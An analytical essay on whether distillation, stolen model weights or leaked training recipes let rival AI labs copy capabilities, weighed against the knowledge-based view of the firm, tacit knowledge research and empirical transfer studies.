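# Distillation, model weights and tacit knowledge in the copying of AI capabilities

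## What can be copied from an AI developer, and the argument that copying defeats tacit knowledge

A large language model is a computer program that answers requests in text or code and can also operate other software for its user. A handful of companies, usually called labs, build the most capable ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of the data, specialised labour and computing power for a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars. A rival can get some of what that money bought without spending it. It can question the finished model and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. It can also run a copy of the model itself if the developer publishes one or someone steals one.

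Copying of this kind is hard to reconcile with the knowledge-based view of the firm, an established account that Bruce Kogut and Udo Zander set out in 1992. In this view, firms exist, and differ, because of what they know and how well they create, share and recombine that knowledge. Much of it is tacit, meaning that people use it but have not put it, or cannot put it, into words or documents, so a rival struggles to reproduce it. But a rival that can take the model itself seems to need none of the know-how that went into making it. Whether tacit knowledge still protects AI labs depends on what exactly the rival takes, which is easiest to see from how a lab makes a model.

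### How a lab makes a language model

Text enters a language model as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes through many layers of simple calculating units. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight, and the weights determine what the model does with its input. Developers set the weights through training instead of writing them by hand. The model processes an example, and an algorithm measures the error in the result and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Training repeats this step a very large number of times.

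*K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives an unusually complete account of how the team trained six models, the largest of which has about 379 billion weights. In pretraining, the first stage, a model repeatedly predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and from this it acquires most of its knowledge and its general command of language. The largest K2 model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. Because pretraining takes most of the computing power, the team settled its main choices beforehand with small experiments. It fitted a rule across several model sizes for how large the adjustments to the weights should be, and chose its data mixture by predicting how each candidate would score at full scale. According to Bengio and colleagues, pretraining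 at the leading labs occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

The K2 Team then continued training the model to predict the next token, using about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including long documents and records of models carrying out tasks. It calls this stage mid-training.

Post-training is the training that comes after a model has learned to predict text, and it relies mainly on two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example requests with good responses and train the model to produce similar responses. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and receives a score, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may reflect the preferences of human judges or, for mathematics and code, an automatic check of the answer.

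The K2 Team used both. It trained five separate versions of its largest model with reinforcement learning, each in one domain: search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, or following instructions and abstaining where appropriate. It then merged the five into a single model by combining their weights, which took a few minutes. Tests of the merged model revealed gaps, such as trouble with unfamiliar formats in the software that lets a model act on a computer, and the team used a last round of worked examples to try to fix them. The post-training took 13.3 days.

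The public uses a system built around the model. The lab adds filters, web access and other tools, and gives people access through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' own programs send requests. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the distinction with GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that contains several models. If the lab keeps its model closed, the weights stay on machines it controls and users receive only the responses. If it releases an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights, usually without the training data or a full account of how the lab trained the model.

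### Four things a rival might obtain

Suppose a lab called Halden has just released the best model on the market, Halden-4. Customers use it through an API, and Halden's staff have started work on Halden-5. A rival called Orrin wants to catch up.

Outputs are the easiest thing for Orrin to get. It opens an account, sends Halden-4 a million programming problems and stores the replies. It can then train its own model to produce similar text, but it does not have Halden-4 itself. If Halden closes the account, Orrin keeps the replies it has and gets no more. The replies are also not enough for distillation in the original sense. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs* explains that the original technique trains the student model to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, and that APIs do not expose the information this requires.

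Orrin could also get the weights themselves, if an employee stole the file or Halden published it. The final weights of the largest K2 model take up 758 gigabytes, about two bytes for each number, so a file like this fits on a one-terabyte drive. With the file and enough chips, Orrin could run Halden-4 for as long as it liked, and Halden could not cut it off. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write that stolen weights give the thief "immediate, deployable capability". The thief can run the model, adjust it by further training and profit from it without spending anything on research. But the file does not contain Halden's training text as a collection Orrin could reuse, or a log of the experiments that Halden tried and dropped.

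That material belongs to the training recipe, which is the data, code, settings and order of steps Halden used to make the model. The published recipe for the K2 models includes 21.6 terabytes of training data, 17 collections of code and the logs of 58 training runs. The K2 Team says developers of open-weight models rarely release such things. A recipe can also include small, peculiar details. When the K2 Team applied its usual reinforcement learning in mathematics to its smallest model, the variety of the model's responses collapsed, so the team switched to alternating rounds of mathematics and coding. A rival with that model's weights would benefit from the fix, but having the recipe would let the rival learn about it and use it again.

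If Orrin obtains only Halden-4's recipe, it still needs chips and engineers to turn the recipe into a model. It should then have something close to Halden-4, and it can apply the same methods to later models of its own. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a recipe can exist at once as code, as internal documents and as knowledge in its developers' heads. Some techniques fit into a few sentences of ordinary conversation, while others take tens of thousands of lines of code. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats model weights and research ideas as separate secrets, and as the two main kinds of sensitive information that an AI developer has.

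The last item is Halden itself, the organisation able to make the next model. It includes the researchers and engineers, how they divide the work, the machines they use, and their judgement about which experiments deserve a large share of those machines. Orrin could get all of this by buying Halden, or part of it by hiring people away. The organisation differs from the recipe for Halden-4, which records decisions that people at Halden have already made, because its job is to write the recipe for Halden-5, which does not exist yet.

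These distinctions correspond to the options open to a competitor. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, considers how a lab with a tenth of its rivals' computing power might stay competitive. The lab can train on a stronger model's outputs if it has access to that model. It can reproduce other labs' innovations by reconstructing parts of their recipes from publications, gossip and new hires. Or it can invent faster than they do, which requires an organisation at least as good as theirs. Epoch judges that only faster invention offers a chance of overtaking the leaders, since the other two options mainly help a lab catch up.

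### The argument

The case that copying defeats tacit knowledge has four premises:

1. A lab's lead over its rivals rests on the capability of its models.
2. The outputs or the weights of a model carry that capability.
3. A rival can get the outputs or the weights for much less than it costs to develop the model.
4. The copy keeps its value, or the rival can improve it, without the maker's know-how.

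Therefore tacit knowledge no longer protects the lab's lead.

Parts of this argument have already been published. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), in which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, publicly accuses three Chinese labs, says that distillation lets competitors acquire powerful capabilities "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost" of independent development. This amounts to claiming that a model's outputs carry its capabilities and are cheap to obtain. A July 2026 statement from Anthropic makes a similar claim about the price of weights, saying that open-weight models cost nothing beyond the computing power needed to run them. Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it sells access to its models and campaigns for policies against distillation, and neither text discusses tacit knowledge. Investors also have a stake in whether capabilities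 can be copied. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), whether a developer can defend its private information depends largely on whether a competitor can recover much of its value by querying a frontier model and training on the outputs.

The argument needs every one of its premises. If copying Halden-4 cost Orrin as much as developing it, Halden would have no reason to worry about copying. If the copy became outdated within months and only Halden's staff knew how to update it, Orrin would need another copy, and the staff's know-how would still protect Halden. Because the premises contain the word "or", the argument can succeed for weights and fail for outputs, or succeed for a rival that only wants to use the copy and fail for one that wants to build on it, so evidence about one route cannot settle the other.

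The premise about know-how requires only that Orrin can manage without Halden's know-how, and Orrin may still need some of its own. Perhaps only a team that has trained large models before can do anything useful with a million stored replies. In that case, Halden's tacit knowledge would give it no protection against Orrin but a good deal against a newcomer with money and no experience, so the conclusion has to be limited to a particular rival.

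### Two senses of "capability"

A bigger difficulty is that "capability" has two meanings, and the argument is valid only if it uses the same one throughout. AI researchers mostly use the word for what a model such as Halden-4 does, like solving programming problems or summarising documents without mistakes. People who study firms use it for what a firm such as Halden can reliably and repeatedly make or do.

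If "capability" means what a model does, then Halden leads because Halden-4 does more than any other model. Orrin copies Halden-4 cheaply, the copy keeps working, and the lead is gone. This argument is valid, but it only concerns the lead on a particular day. Six months later Halden releases Halden-5, and Orrin, with its copy of Halden-4, is behind again. On this reading, the argument depends heavily on the premise that a lab's lead rests on its models' capability, because that premise treats a lead as nothing more than having the better model now. How much that matters in practice depends on whether labs can make new models faster than their rivals can copy them.

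"Capability" can also mean what a firm can make. In this sense, Halden's lead is its ability to keep making better models than anyone else, which few would dispute. The doubtful premise is now that outputs or weights carry the capability, because this would mean that a file of the model's replies or weights contains the ability to make Halden-5. That might be true to some degree, but it is a much stronger claim than that a copied model runs.

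The argument that copying defeats tacit knowledge is most persuasive when the meaning of "capability" shifts partway through, from what a lab can make to what its current model does. It is natural to grant that a lab's lasting lead rests on what it can make, and that a rival with the weights has a model that does the same things. These claims can both be true without implying anything about the lead, because the rival hasn't copied what the lead rests on. The argument also needs the premise that anyone who has the model can make what the lab can make. A model able to do the lab's own research would go some way towards making that premise true, because the model could then make some of what the lab can make.

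Brass-Gershovich and colleagues draw the same boundary. They say that stealing weights gives the thief a particular model to use, while stealing an insight into training gives "the capacity to build frontier AI", provided that the thief has the computing power, data and engineering talent to act on it. Because of that condition, even the recipe falls short of $F$.

Most published comparisons between labs measure $M$. One common measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines results from many standard tests, called benchmarks, into one score per model. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 of these benchmarks. The statistical method estimates each model's capability $C$ and each benchmark's difficulty $D$ on the same scale, so that a model should score 50% on a benchmark where $C = D$, and better results on harder benchmarks raise its ECI score. Only differences between models' ECI scores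 are meaningful, because Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. A gap of 8 points is roughly the difference from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

Developers can tune a model to well-known benchmarks, and Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make their models look closer to the frontier than they are. But the index would leave $F$ out even if no developer did this. It uses only benchmark results, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* rules out any assumption about the organisation behind a model or the computing power it used. If Orrin ran the stolen Halden-4 file on its own machines under the same test conditions, its copy would have the same expected ECI as the original.

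## Kogut and Zander on why a firm's knowledge is hard to copy

The knowledge-based view concerns what a firm can make, and why other firms struggle to make the same thing. In *Knowledge of the Firm, Combinative Capabilities, and the Replication of Technology*, Kogut and Zander (1992) argued that people form firms, instead of buying and selling each other's services, because they share and transfer knowledge better inside a firm than across a market. Economists had usually explained firms as a way to save on transaction costs. Two businesses that depend on each other have to negotiate contracts and guard against opportunism, meaning cheating and similar self-interested behaviour, and a merger spares them some of that trouble. Kogut and Zander thought the advantage in sharing knowledge could explain firms without appealing to opportunism.

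Kogut and Zander's answer works only if knowledge is hard to transfer, but many economists had assumed that it was easy. They challenged this assumption in *Knowledge of the firm and the evolutionary theory of the multinational corporation* (1993, reprinted in the *Journal of International Business Studies* in 2003). Richard Caves, for example, had written in 1971 that a successful firm could carry its knowledge of how to serve a market into other countries "at little or no cost". Others had called knowledge a public good, meaning that sharing it with one more user costs nothing. Kogut and Zander responded by citing David Teece, who in 1977 estimated the cost of transferring technology in 27 projects. Transfer costs ranged from 2% to 59% of a project's total cost, and were lower when the firm had transferred the technology before and when the recipient had more experience. Kogut and Zander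 took these costs to come mainly from writing down and teaching complex knowledge, and to have little to do with legal fees or leaks.

A file of model weights costs almost nothing to duplicate, so it fits Caves's description far better than Teece's. The assumption that Kogut and Zander rejected is therefore close to true for a finished AI model, but their reasons for rejecting it concern everything else a firm knows.

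### Information, know-how and the group

Kogut and Zander divide a firm's knowledge into information, which consists of statements of fact, and know-how, which describes how to do something. In the stockroom example from their 1993 paper, "Inventory consists of 100 items" is information, and a rule to order more when only 25 items remain is know-how. In their 1992 paper, knowing who knows what is information, and knowing how to organise a research team is know-how.

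Engineers often pass on information in blueprints, but even a blueprint can omit things that nobody noticed or could easily express. Know-how moves in manuals or with the people who have it. Kogut and Zander cite an earlier study of the transfer of aircraft technology to Japan, in which engineers and workers had to move between sites.

Know-how can be more or less tacit, depending on how much of it people have written down and how easily they can teach it. The stockroom rule, for example, is know-how that fits in one sentence. At the imaginary lab Halden, a list of the data that went into Halden-4 is information. The training code is know-how that Halden has already codified. A researcher's sense of when a faltering training run is worth rescuing is also know-how, and perhaps nobody has written it down.

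Kogut and Zander accept that individuals hold knowledge, but they add that it also shows in the regular ways in which members of a group cooperate. They argued in 1992 that if only individuals held knowledge, a firm could change what it can do simply by changing its staff. Hiring new workers does not change a firm's skills in this way, so some of the knowledge must lie in how people work together, which Kogut and Zander call the firm's organising principles.

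The argument assumes its factual premise, and it establishes less than it may seem to. Suppose Orrin, Halden's rival, hires five of Halden's researchers and its models don't improve. Orrin may be missing the way people at Halden work together, but five people may also have been too few, or Orrin may have given them too few chips. Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that a firm's knowledge is more than the sum of what its members know, not how much more. Orrin might get most of what it wants from the five researchers, or it might have to hire a whole team, which would bring along some of its habits of cooperation.

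Even Peter Buckley and Mark Casson, on the other side of the debate, accepted that teams have skills of their own. They held that multinational companies exist because markets for knowledge work badly, but they also described firms as building a team whose members earn more together than they would separately, and in which any one person is dispensable. Kogut and Zander ask why this advantage should stop at a small team, when large numbers of people can also cooperate by principles that outsiders find hard to identify. They suggest that such knowledge can even belong to a region. Italy was wealthy but invested strikingly little abroad. They guess that this was because the know-how of its most dynamic regions depended on close ties among local businesses, and no single company could take those ties with it.

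### The paradox of replication

A firm that wants to grow has to reproduce what it does well in new plants or new products. Kogut and Zander call this replication, and they call it imitation when a rival reproduces the same capability without the firm's help. Tacit knowledge slows both, so a firm that wants to expand quickly has a reason to make its knowledge less tacit by writing manuals, standardising its procedures and training people to follow them. But a rival that gets hold of the manual, or of someone who has learned from it, can then copy the firm more easily. The 1992 paper treats this as a paradox, because a firm's efforts to grow by replicating its technology also make imitation easier. In a review of research on how organisations learn, *Reconciling Learning Paradoxes Through Improvisation* (Vera and Crossan, 2007) still treated this "transfer-imitation" paradox as one of the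 two main kinds that managers face.

The paradox applies to both an AI lab's know-how and its models. While Halden has ten researchers, they can explain things to each other in conversation. Once it has a thousand, they need shared code and written guidance, which would help a thief as much as they help a new employee. The problem is more extreme for the model itself. Halden replicates Halden-4 by copying the weights onto more machines, without teaching anyone anything, and a rival with the file could do the same.

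Kogut and Zander argue that a firm can stay ahead of imitators by continuing to innovate, so that it already has a better product by the time a copy of its current one appears. They think firms usually gain new skills by recombining existing ones, and they call this ability combinative capability. A rival can't easily acquire it, because it depends on working relationships that people in the firm have built over time. It also limits the firm, because what the firm can attempt next depends largely on what it has done before.

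A firm's accumulated knowledge has value beyond its current products. Kogut and Zander compare combinative capability to a financial option, where someone pays now for the right to act later if it proves worthwhile. Suppose a manufacturer licenses its product to a company abroad. The manufacturer earns fees, but the other company learns how to operate in that market. If the market grows quickly, the manufacturer often regrets the licence, because it has no experience there to build on. Running its own subsidiary might have cost more at first, but would have given it the experience to introduce further products.

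This solution also explains why a firm would codify its knowledge even though doing so helps imitators. On this account, a firm's growth is limited by whether it can replicate its advantage faster than competitors can imitate it. Codification may speed up both replication and imitation, and it is worth doing as long as the firm gains more from the extra speed than its rivals do. A lab that finishes its next model months earlier because it wrote down its methods may gain more than its rivals even if some of the documents leak, but it may not if the leak lets a rival finish a similar model at the same time.

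In *Reproducing Knowledge* (2001), Jan Rivkin suggested a different way to resolve the paradox. In a computer simulation, a firm copying its own strategy had the greatest advantage over imitators when the strategy was moderately complex, provided that the firm knew more than they did about the original success. Anyone can copy a simple strategy, and the firm itself struggles as much as its rivals to copy a highly complex one. Stealing the weights file would remove this advantage for the finished model, since the thief would have every number that the owner has.

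### A test on Swedish inventions

In their 1993 paper, Kogut and Zander tested part of the theory on real technology. If firms are especially good at moving tacit knowledge internally, a firm taking a new product abroad should use its own subsidiary when the knowledge is hard to write down or teach. It should be more willing to license the product to another company when the knowledge is easy to pass on.

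Kogut and Zander started from an existing study of 100 major Swedish innovations and kept only those from after 1960, so that they could find engineers who remembered the history. They approached people who knew 44 innovations from 20 firms and received usable answers about 35 of them. Firms had transferred the ability to manufacture these products to recipients abroad 82 times. Of these transfers, 41 went to wholly owned subsidiaries, and the rest were 26 licences, 12 joint ventures and three contracts of other kinds.

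Kogut and Zander combined the engineers' answers into three scales. Codifiability measured how much of its manufacturing knowledge the firm had documented, and teachability measured how easily new workers could learn it. Complexity measured how many critical, interacting elements the manufacturing involved, using questions about the importance of four types of process. They standardised the answers to each question before adding them up, so that no question would dominate a scale.

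They then fitted a logit model, a standard method for outcomes with two possible values. If $p$ is the probability that a firm transfers the technology to a wholly owned subsidiary, the model is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - 0.32\,K - 0.21\,T + 0.26\,X + \dots$$

where $K$ is codifiability, $T$ is teachability, $X$ is complexity and $a$ is a constant. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of an internal transfer. A negative coefficient therefore means that a higher score on the scale makes a subsidiary less likely. The remaining terms are the age of the technology and the number of earlier transfers, which previous researchers had used as indirect signs of tacitness. Neither had a statistically significant effect.

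The size of the coefficients is hard to judge directly because the three scales have different spreads. The last column of the table therefore shows what a 50% chance of a transfer going to a subsidiary becomes when one scale rises by one standard deviation and everything else stays the same.

| Scale | Coefficient | t-statistic | Chance of a subsidiary, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codifiability | −0.32 | −2.46 | 33% |
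| Teachability | −0.21 | −2.61 | 32% |
| Complexity | +0.26 | 2.14 | 65% |

All three effects go in the direction that Kogut and Zander predicted, are significant at the 5% level, and are large enough to matter to a manager. But the evidence is weaker than a sample of 82 transfers would suggest, because the transfers involve only 35 innovations and several transfers of the same product are not independent of each other. The scores for each product also rest on the judgement of one engineer, or of two who answered different parts of the questionnaire. The effects became less significant when Kogut and Zander grouped joint ventures with subsidiaries instead of licences. They attribute this partly to the unequal group sizes (53 cases against 29), but prefer the explanation that partners in a joint venture remain separate communities with separate knowledge.

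A transaction-cost theorist could also have predicted these results. A firm worried about being cheated would also keep its most tacit technology in-house, because it is hard to write a licence for knowledge that nobody can describe precisely, and hard to tell whether the other side has kept to it. Kogut and Zander reply that the choice can be fully explained without this worry if it is cheaper for a firm to transfer the technology to its own subsidiary. They may be right, but the survey can't distinguish between the two explanations, because it recorded which route a firm chose and not what each route would have cost.

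The test is also limited as evidence about copying AI models, because the Swedish firms were passing on knowledge to recipients they had chosen and wanted to help. It shows how tacitness affects a willing teacher, but not that tacitness stops a rival. The firms were also transferring the ability to manufacture a product rather than the product itself. A competitor that buys a Swedish machine still has to work out how to build another, so manufacturing know-how protects the machine-maker's sales of the current product as well as its lead on the next one. Once an AI model's weights are out, the lab's know-how can protect only the next model.

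### What slowed imitators down

Zander and Kogut turned to imitation in a later article, *Knowledge and the Speed of the Transfer and Imitation of Organizational Capabilities* (1995), which draws on the same questionnaire. It looks at how long a firm took to transfer the ability to manufacture its new product, and how long a competitor took to imitate that product. If the paradox of replication is right, codified and teachable knowledge should shorten both times.

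Zander and Kogut found that firms transferred a manufacturing capability sooner when they had codified it well and could teach it easily. But they do not report codifiability or teachability among the determinants of the time to imitation. The determinants they report are how common knowledge of the manufacturing process already was among competitors, and how much the innovating firm kept recombining its capabilities to improve the product or the process. Rivals took longer to imitate a firm that kept improving, so in this data continued improvement delayed imitation more than tacitness did.

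This result is awkward for anyone who takes the knowledge-based view to mean that tacit knowledge keeps rivals out. One likely reason is that a rival can offer a similar product without learning how the innovator makes the original. It can study the product and manufacture its own version by different methods, so it matters little whether the innovator's methods are written down or known only to its workers. Distillation resembles this kind of imitation, since Orrin never needs to see Halden's training notes.

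Orrin does need code and staff, however, so the other finding also applies. Competitors that already share the process knowledge can use it to imitate, but others have to acquire it first. Know-how can therefore still be a barrier, but its strength depends on the gap between what the innovator and a particular rival know. Even thoroughly tacit knowledge gives little protection if five competitors have each learned it through their own experience.

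The 1995 finding about continuous improvement bears on the premise that a copy keeps its value without the maker's know-how, because each new model from Halden makes a copy of Halden-4 worth less. Tacit knowledge doesn't keep the current model from being copied, but it may still protect Halden indirectly by helping it make the next one. Kogut and Zander's account of combinative capability implies this, since on their account new skills depend on relationships that outsiders cannot easily reproduce. So the 1995 result doesn't refute the knowledge-based view, but it places the protection in the firm's ability to replace its product rather than in the existing product.

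The result warrants caution, partly because the sample had only a few dozen products. A moderate effect of codification on imitation could easily go unnoticed in a sample that small, so the lack of a detected effect is weaker evidence than the effects that did appear. Slow imitation may also partly cause improvement, because a firm that nobody has copied yet has more time and profit with which to improve its product. Finally, the sample included only firms that had made a major innovation, which leaves out those whose products failed or whose rivals overtook them early.

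Swedish manufacturing also moved slowly by the standards of AI. In the 1993 sample, technologies were on average about eight years old when firms transferred them. AI labs replace their leading models within months, but a rival can also collect a model's outputs in days or copy a weights file in hours. The Swedish results can't show whether labs replace their models faster than rivals can copy them.

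### Whether knowledge can explain firms

The tests did not settle whether Kogut and Zander had explained why firms exist. Nicolai Foss argued in *Knowledge-Based Approaches to the Theory of the Firm* (1996) that they had not. He made the same criticism of Kathleen Conner's 1991 attempt to build a theory of the firm from the resources that firms own. Foss thought one could not say much about why firms exist without bringing in something like opportunism or moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when others bear the consequences.

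A research team illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a dozen engineers work well together because they share a vocabulary and know each other's strengths. They could have all this as independent contractors who sign a new agreement for every project, so shared knowledge explains why they should keep working together but not why one company should employ them all. Foss would explain that by what might go wrong with the contracts. For example, an engineer could hold back a crucial piece of work until the others agreed to pay more, and a common employer makes this harder.

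Kogut and Zander replied in the same year, in *What Firms Do?*. They argued that people come to identify with the firm they work for, and that this shared identity gives them common rules and expectations, which make it easier to coordinate, communicate and learn. Contractors who merely know the same things would lack this identity. The 1992 account needed to explain why knowledge should be easier to share inside a firm than outside it, and the reply supplies a reason. It is less convincing about why the group has to be a firm, because people also identify with a profession, a university or an open-source project, and some of these groups cooperate very well without a common employer.

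Foss's objection does little harm to the claim that a firm's knowledge is hard to copy. Foss even allows that knowledge-based theories, properly interpreted, may help explain a firm's boundaries and internal organisation. A lab could exist only because of the need for enforceable contracts and still know things its rivals do not. But how secure that knowledge is depends on who is right. If pay and contracts hold Halden's researchers together, Orrin can hope to assemble an equally good team by offering better terms. If Kogut and Zander are right about identity, the same people would need time at Orrin before they worked together as well as they had at Halden, however much Orrin paid them.

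In 2003, looking back on their 1993 paper, Kogut and Zander attacked what they called the "Lego" view of knowledge, in which knowledge comes in modules that firms can buy and sell. This was consistent with their argument since 1992. If part of a firm's know-how lies in how its members cooperate, a buyer who takes one piece leaves behind some of what made it useful. Model weights are a hard case for them because Orrin can use a weights file like a Lego brick, without knowing anyone who helped make it. Training code is less like a brick. Orrin could run Halden's code, but if the code relies on Halden's way of labelling data, or contains a fix for a problem that only three people remember, Orrin may need the people who understand those details to change it safely.

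## Tacit knowledge told apart from secrecy, complexity and scarce resources

Suppose Orrin obtains Halden's training code, runs it, and ends up with a worse model than Halden's. Halden may have tacit knowledge that Orrin lacks, but it may also have kept part of the recipe secret, or Orrin may have too few chips or too little experience. The difference matters because Orrin could steal a secret or buy more chips, but neither would necessarily provide knowledge that Halden's engineers have never put into words.

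### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist and philosopher. *Tacit knowledge and its antonyms* (2012) discusses his slogan that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, can't explain how they stay upright. A lab could write down some of its tacit knowledge if it wanted to, but perhaps nobody could put the rest into words.

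The sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, a classification he defends in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words, but its holders haven't done so, perhaps because they don't realise that the other person needs to hear it. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community's way of doing things, and people acquire it by taking part. In Collins's example of a master baker, a machine can take over much of the baker's work, but judging whether an imperfect loaf is acceptable depends on standards that a community shares.

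Collins thinks people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit. He sees no way to do this for collective knowledge, though he allows that someone may find one. Most skilled work involves all three kinds, and they feel the same to a learner, who has to spend time with someone who already has the knowledge. So if Orrin makes progress only after hiring someone from Halden, that does not show which kind Orrin was missing. If the knowledge was relational, Halden could lose its protection as soon as someone asked the right question and wrote down the answer. Collective knowledge should protect Halden for longer. Somatic knowledge probably matters little in training language models, which involves hardly any manual skill.

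### Copying a laser

The classic evidence comes from *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), a study of how British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at much higher pressure than its predecessors. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, first operated one in 1968 and announced it in 1970. In 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their scientists, and later visited the five North American laboratories involved in passing on the technique.

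The laser was a good case for studying tacit knowledge because anyone could tell whether a copy worked. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and someone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days. A shortage of money or equipment therefore can't explain why newcomers found the laser so hard to build.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or an exchange of staff. Of the 12 transfers of information Collins traced, four involved a longer stay at another laboratory. Scientists also twice described failing to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

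Even a visit to a successful laboratory often led to a failed attempt and another visit, because the hosts did not know which features mattered. The success of one laser depended on the inductance of a transformer, an electrical property that people then considered insignificant. A scientist from Origin noticed this only because of his previous experience. In another case, a laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely, which one recipient found impossibly difficult. But another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one had built a working laser with lengths of aluminium banister rail as electrodes.

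However, the physicists also withheld information from each other. Some answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, and one said he had told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". A member of Origin remarked that a published article always proves that its authors have done something but never lets anyone else do it. Authors may have left out things they could easily have written down, so the failures from written sources are weak evidence of tacit knowledge. The failures after open visits are stronger evidence. Collins also warned that the case was probably unusually favourable to his argument, because the field was new and experimental.

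A laboratory did not always need to learn from the inventor. Origin later developed a more sophisticated version of the laser, and a British government laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind.

### Secrecy

Decades later, Collins judged that much of what the laser builders had to learn was relational tacit knowledge. He includes secrets in this category because a learner has to get both withheld and overlooked details from the person who knows them. For a firm worried about copying, it makes more sense to separate secrets from overlooked details, since a secret may already be written down.

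Secrecy protected DuPont's process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. According to *Design as an Isolating Mechanism for Capturing Value from Innovation* (Sharapov and MacAulay, 2022), the process gave DuPont a long-lasting advantage in quality and efficiency until someone stole the knowledge behind it and sold it to rivals. The thief could take this knowledge because DuPont had codified it in blueprints, sketches and notes.

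A firm can also design a product so that it reveals less. Sharapov and MacAulay cite encasing computer circuits in resin that nobody can remove without destroying the device. Halden does something similar if its API returns Halden-4's text but withholds each token's probability. Those probabilities are not tacit, because Halden's computers calculate them exactly and could send them to Orrin at any time.

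### Other things a rival may lack

Sometimes nobody knows why a method works. Economists call this causal ambiguity, an idea that goes back to a 1982 paper by Steven Lippman and Richard Rumelt. Szulanski (1996) explains in *Exploring Internal Stickiness* that with causal ambiguity, the precise reasons for success or failure in reproducing a capability remain unclear even afterwards. One British group told Collins that it had built a seemingly exact copy of a working laser. The copy failed, and the group gave up without finding out why. Another scientist had four theories of how such lasers worked, all contradicting each other.

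Causal ambiguity can occur even when a firm has written everything down. Halden might have a complete record of the forty changes it made between two models and still not know which of them made the newer one better. Halden can repeat all forty, but if Orrin copies only twenty, neither company can say in advance whether it has copied the ones that matter. Tacit knowledge can be one cause of this uncertainty, because a skill that nobody can describe is hard to analyse.

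Sometimes people cannot tell whether the missing ingredient is knowledge at all. For about 20 years, physicists at Moscow State University reported that vibrations in sapphire crystals died away much more slowly than in any Western measurement. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, describes how Western scientists could not tell whether the Russians had a better technique or better crystals. In 1999 a group at Glasgow University, working with a visitor from Moscow, obtained a comparable result with a crystal he had brought. They then got a similar result with sapphire grown in America, which suggests that the technique had made the difference. Much of what they learned from the visitor was patience, as he would adjust the apparatus by tiny amounts for days before he accepted a disappointing measurement.

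Some assets take time to build up, a barrier Ingemar Dierickx and Karel Cool examined in 1989. If Halden has five years of customer bug reports, Orrin may know exactly what they contain and how Halden gathered them, but it still can't collect five years of its own by next month, even with a much larger budget. Buying or stealing Halden's reports would solve the problem at once, which wouldn't be true if Orrin lacked a skill instead.

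A rival may also be unable to use what it obtains. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal defined absorptive capacity as the ability to recognise, take in and apply outside knowledge, and argued in 1990 that it depends largely on what a firm already knows. The number of visits a laboratory needed before its laser worked depended partly on the expertise it started with. *How Much to Copy?* (Csaszar and Siggelkow, 2010) cites research in which only firms with experience of oil-refining research could adopt innovations in synthetic fuels. Orrin has this capacity, unlike a newcomer with money but no experience.

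Finally, a rival can copy an innovation perfectly and still fail to profit from it. David Teece pointed out in 1986 that to make money from an innovation, a firm usually also needs what he called complementary assets, such as factories, distribution and customer support. If Orrin has a perfect copy of Halden-4 but no data centres to run it for millions of people, Halden may keep most of its customers, and so its market lead, even though the model itself is no longer protected.

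### Why knowledge moves slowly even inside a firm

Szulanski asked eight companies about attempts to transfer a successful practice from one of their own units to another. Most of these obstacles should be small within a company, because colleagues have less reason than competitors to hide things, and patents or confidentiality rules interfere less often.

The survey covered 122 transfers of 38 practices, from software development procedures to accounting methods. Szulanski sent questionnaires to the unit that already used the practice, the unit adopting it and a third party who had observed the transfer. He received 271 replies. The questions covered nine possible barriers to the transfer and five measures of its difficulty, including delays, overspending and problems at each stage.

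He then used canonical correlation, which weights the barriers and the measures of difficulty so that the two weighted totals correlate as strongly as possible. The correlation was 0.87. The recipient's lack of absorptive capacity had by far the largest weight, at just over 0.5, followed by causal ambiguity at 0.34 and a distant or difficult relationship between the two units at 0.33. Poor motivation, which managers usually blamed, had a weight of only 0.18 for the recipient and 0.05 for the source.

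The main analysis could use only 87 of the 271 replies, because many people had skipped questions about the outcome. When Szulanski dropped the outcome measure, he could use 142 replies, and the same three barriers ranked highest. The choice of transfers is a bigger problem, because he asked the companies to favour cases that had shown signs of difficulty, and the sample included few abandoned attempts. The study also doesn't establish that these barriers cause the difficulty they accompany.

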